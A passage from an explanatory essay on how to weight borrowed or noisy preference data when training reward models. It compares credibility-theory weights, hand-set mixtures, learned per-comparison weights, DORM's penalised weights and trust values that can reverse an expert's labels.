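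A network may also learn to tell nurses' questions from other people's and apply different preferences to each, which would make the exact weight matter less. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic saw something like this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained reward models on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and varied a multiplier on the harmlessness loss. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

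Average accuracy on the two tests was higher with a multiplier of 2 or 3 than with 1. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness ones, so a multiplier of 2.2 on the harmlessness comparisons would give both kinds the same total weight. Since the average also counted both tests equally, the best multiplier probably reflects that scoring method, whereas a credibility weight would depend on noise and heterogeneity.

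Fine-tuning a large model can also leave part of the borrowed bias in place, however long it continues. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, analyse linear regression with two important features and a great many weak, irrelevant ones. The model can fit a small set of direct labels through the weak features, without fully correcting its weights on the important ones. The share of the original error that remains after n direct labels is roughly

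λ / (λ + n), where λ is the total variance of the weak features

This has the same form as 1 − Z, with λ in place of k. But λ is a property of the model's features and does not depend on how much groups differ, so the implied weight would be right only by chance.

### Mixtures set by hand

Anthropic trained its early reward models on borrowed preference data before fine-tuning them on a small preference dataset. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) calls this earlier stage, which follows ordinary language-model training, "preference model pre-training". Anthropic added it because high-quality human feedback is expensive. The borrowed data consisted of 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages. Most of the preferences came from users' votes.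 For Wikipedia, the preferred passage was the one that remained after an editor reverted suspected vandalism.

The researchers trained on each source once, so StackExchange, the largest, made up about 70% of the mixture. They set the learning rate to a tenth of the language-model rate in this stage and to a hundredth in fine-tuning. With 500 direct pairs, the extra stage clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs it helped less, as credibility theory predicts.

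They also found a case where pretraining did harm. They gave 676 symbols an arbitrary ranking, pretrained models on scrambled versions of it, and then fine-tuned them on the original. The more scrambled the ranking, the more direct data the model needed, and beyond a certain point it learned more slowly than a model with no pretraining. A correct credibility weight on the direct data would have risen towards 1 as the borrowed ranking became less relevant, but a fixed fine-tuning recipe can't adjust to that change.

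Real pretraining also worked badly when the model learned only to score the better text higher. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up trivial features such as length, and they fixed the problem by also training it to imitate the better text.

Bai and colleagues used the same kind of pretraining, then mixed their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons mostly without adjusting the proportions. Reward models trained on helpfulness alone gave well-calibrated probabilities, while those trained on the mixture were slightly under-confident, as one would expect if the two kinds of labels sometimes conflict.

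In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes choosing sampling ratios by experiment. It had collected 1.4 million comparisons and added 1.5 million from open-source datasets. Because helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. The helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, mixed in equal parts with comparisons sampled from its safety data and from the open-source sets. The safety model's training data was 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data.

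The 10% helped most on pairs in which both answers were safe, which made up 47% of Meta's safety comparisons. Safety doesn't distinguish the answers in those pairs, so the model has to rank them by another criterion. Credibility theory doesn't account for this benefit because it treats borrowed labels as a biased measurement of the same quantity, not as information about a different one.

Meta kept the open-source data because it saw no negative transfer and hoped the variety would make the reward model harder to exploit. It trained for only one pass through the data because longer training had led to overfitting. In the nurses' example, with a million direct labels, even a slightly biased borrowed set would do harm if weighted heavily. A large network that can keep the sources apart may avoid this.

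Some recent work still takes its data proportions from earlier systems. The training set in *EnGRICH* (2026) has 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which also have critiques derived from human critiques. This 1:4 ratio of pairs with critiques to pairs without follows the design of an earlier system.

Banerjee and colleagues found that mixtures of human and AI labels mostly did worse than the better source alone, and they advise developers to commit to a single source. But they varied only how they divided the budget and gave every label the same weight, so their result does not rule out a weighted mixture.

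### A weight for each borrowed comparison

ABC-Align learns two weights for the whole of a training set. Driss and colleagues learn a separate weight, wᵢ, for every borrowed comparison, and use the direct labels to judge the result. This requires solving one problem inside another:

inner problem: train a reward model to minimise the sum of wᵢ × (loss on borrowed comparison i)

outer problem: choose the weights, none below zero, so that this reward model has the lowest loss on the direct labels

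To solve the outer problem, the method calculates a metagradient. For each borrowed comparison, this is the rate at which the loss on the direct labels would change if that comparison had slightly more weight during training. All the weights start at 1. After some training, the method lowers the weights of comparisons that increased the direct loss and raises the weights of those that reduced it. It repeats this over several complete training runs.

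The calculation has to trace the effect of each weight through many training steps. Driss and colleagues usually update the weights after each tenth of a run. Tracing one step at a time, as some earlier methods did, worked much worse. Driss and colleagues suggest that this may explain earlier disappointing results with learned weights.

In the length example, giving more weight to comparisons that the longer answer won would raise the length bonus and therefore the loss on the nurses' labels, so the method lowers those weights. If they fall to 0.44 while the others stay at 1, the predicted rate is 0.40 and the loss on the nurses' labels can't fall any further. But 0.40 is the nurses' own average, with all its noise. For a single rate, fully optimising the weights is equivalent to setting Z to 1, and the borrowed data reduces noise only if the developer stops optimising earlier. A real reward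 model also has to learn many things that the direct labels barely cover, and it can still learn those from the reweighted comparisons.

A separate weight for each comparison is no use for data that arrives later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learn a rule that calculates the weight from the text:

w = log(1 + e^(a·φ + b))

Here φ is a list of 4,608 numbers, taken from an existing language model, that represents the prompt and the two answers. The method learns a and b, and the formula always gives a positive weight. The rule did about as well as separate weights. Driss and colleagues learned the rule with a reward model of half a billion parameters, and it also improved models up to 14 times as large, including on comparisons not used to learn it.

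### What learned weights achieved

The main training set contained 155,577 votes from Arena, a public site for comparing language models. One target was a set of preferences about science, mathematics and coding, labeled by qualified annotators or by correctness checks. Without weights, the loss on unseen pairs from this target was 0.6631, barely better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.5572, equivalent to raising the typical probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice from 0.52 to 0.57.

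Driss and colleagues also tried methods that score each borrowed comparison once and discard the worst. In that test, the best of these had a loss of 0.619, compared with 0.578 for learned weights. Discarding a lot of data created a new length bias. The shorter answer had won 40.3% of all the votes but 80.6% of the tenth that one method kept. The reward model trained on that tenth had a loss of 1.739, far worse than guessing.

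To test AI labels, they combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that agreed with the human voters 68% of the time. The target was a set of expert-level questions from Arena. When every label had the same weight, the mixture did no better than the human votes alone, which is consistent with what Banerjee and colleagues found for unweighted mixtures. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source alone. The test set had only 547 pairs, so small differences could be due to chance.

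Direct labels can train the reward model, set the weights, or be split between the two. Driss and colleagues compared these uses with about 1,700 to 6,796 directly labeled science and coding pairs, added to 33,000 Arena votes. At every size, using 250 direct pairs to set the weights and the rest for training gave the lowest test loss, lower than training on all the direct pairs. The run that trained on all of them probably gave them the same weight as the Arena votes. If so, a simple multiplier on the direct pairs might have closed part of the gap.

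Because the direct data is used only to evaluate the finished model, it can take a form that would be hard to train on. Driss and colleagues also chose weights to make the reward model rank language models in the same order as Arena's voters did. In nine tests on language models left out of training, the median rank correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.83 without weights. A hospital could similarly use its nurses' overall ranking of assistants, if it had enough assistants to rank.

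### Biased labels and one weight per source

Driss and colleagues prove an idealised result about biased labels, using the same regression model as before. Half of the borrowed labels are correct, and the rest contain an error of size δ that is related to an irrelevant feature. If a developer trains on all the borrowed labels and then fine-tunes on a small, fixed number of correct direct ones, the expected error stays above a positive constant times δ², however much borrowed data there is. If the developer instead finds the subset of borrowed labels that produces the best model as measured on the direct labels, the error falls to zero as the borrowed data grows, even with only four direct labels.

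One weight for the whole source can't achieve this, because it scales correct and incorrect labels equally. It changes how strongly the source pulls the estimate, but not the value the source pulls it towards. Suppose half of the 4,000 borrowed labels come from careful readers, who choose the longer answer 40% of the time, and half from hurried readers, who choose it 80% of the time. A single weight pulls the nurses' estimate towards the average of 0.60. Separate weights could remove the hurried readers' labels, leaving 2,000 labels with an average of 0.40.

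The theorem assumes that the developer can search every subset of a given size, which is impossible with a real dataset, and it doesn't show that metagradients would find the best one. It also requires a large group of correct labels, which an AI judge that favours long answers on every pair doesn't supply. Finally, the error that fine-tuning is certain to leave can be tiny. With λ at 1 and 40 direct labels, the proof guarantees an error of only about 0.0001δ².

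### How much direct feedback the method needs

Direct feedback was not scarce in these experiments. The science and coding target had 6,796 pairs and the expert target had 3,000, and the method used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop. At 419 seconds each, 3,000 comparisons would take nurses about 350 hours. With k at 23, 3,000 labels would have a credibility weight of 0.99, so a hospital estimating a single rate would have almost no reason to borrow. The test with 250 pairs suggests that far fewer pairs are needed to set the weights, but the training data also included at least 1,400 other direct pairs.

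The method can also overfit. With separate weights for 155,577 comparisons and only 3,000 direct pairs to fit them to, many sets of weights will match those pairs by chance. Driss and colleagues report that in this case the first few updates improved results on unseen expert questions and later ones made them worse. Even the rule based on text has 4,609 parameters, more than there are direct pairs in the expert target. Stopping early keeps the weights close to 1, which is a form of shrinkage, but choosing when to stop requires additional direct labels. A hospital with 40 comparisons could probably learn at most one or two weights.

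All seven of the paper's authors are affiliated with Arena, which supplied most of the data, or with a company called Hiddenweights. Both have an interest in the method's success, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

### Shrinking the weights themselves

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, reduce the risk of overfitting by adding a penalty to the outer problem:

loss on the validation set + β × sum of (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

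The validation set corresponds to the direct labels, and β controls how far the weights can move from their starting values, wᵢ⁰. The starting values are higher for comparisons on which the reward model is uncertain and lower for those on which its prediction disagrees with the label, since such labels may be mistakes. In practice, Zhang and colleagues learn only one weight for each of the five datasets, to save computation. Five weights are hard to overfit with thousands of validation pairs, but they can't separate good labels from bad ones within a dataset.

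The reward model was trained on 50,000 examples from five datasets, with 3,500 more for validation. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench. The first two methods also used the validation examples for training, so all four used the same data.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.3% |
| Starting weights only | 86.4% |
| Learned weights without the penalty | 89.1% |
| Learned weights with the penalty | 90.2% |

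With 10,000 validation examples, DORM reached 91.5%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training on all 60,000 examples. As in Driss and colleagues' test, direct data was more useful for setting weights than as ordinary training data. The two uses are harder to separate here, because DORM's final model also learns from the validation examples.

The validation examples appear to come from the same five datasets as the training data, so a bias common to all five would go unnoticed. The average weight of OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counteract common biases in AI judges, fell from 0.16 to 0.06, the lowest of the five. This may be because the dataset is noisy, but if the validation set favours long answers, the method will also give less weight to data that corrects this bias.

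### Reversing an expert's labels

Neither method allows negative weights, so the most it can do with a misleading source is ignore it. Yet someone who always picks the worse answer provides as much information as someone who always picks the better one. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this information by giving each expert a trust value, α, that can be negative:

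P(expert prefers A to B) = σ(α × [r(A) − r(B)])

The method learns the reward together with a trust value, α, for each expert. If α is positive, the expert's choices count as given. If it is near zero, they have almost no effect, and if it is negative, they are reversed.

The labels alone can't show which experts are reliable. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the reversed model fits the labels equally well. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with equal trust in every expert and no difference between rewards, which makes the first training step follow the majority. The table compares how often this starting point and a large random starting reward led to the correct direction in 200 simulations.

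| Experts | Equal start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 who answers at random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

If the hospital's nurses are one source among several and the others all favour long answers, the method could treat the nurses as adversaries and reverse their choices. Fixing the nurses' trust value at 1 would prevent this reversal. Hosseini and colleagues suggest outside reference points of this kind as future work.

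The experiments used simulated robots, not language models. In one task, three experts were reliable and one always gave the wrong answer. A robot arm trained with the method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when trained on the true reward. It hardly ever succeeded when trained with a method that trusted all four experts equally.

Real judges are rarely wrong so consistently. In the simulations, an expert who only sometimes gave reversed answers ended up with a trust value near zero or slightly positive. The AI judge in the hospital's example agrees with the nurses on 70 of 100 pairs, so it would probably get a positive value. The method applies that one value to all of the judge's choices, so it would keep the judge's preference for long answers along with everything the judge gets right.
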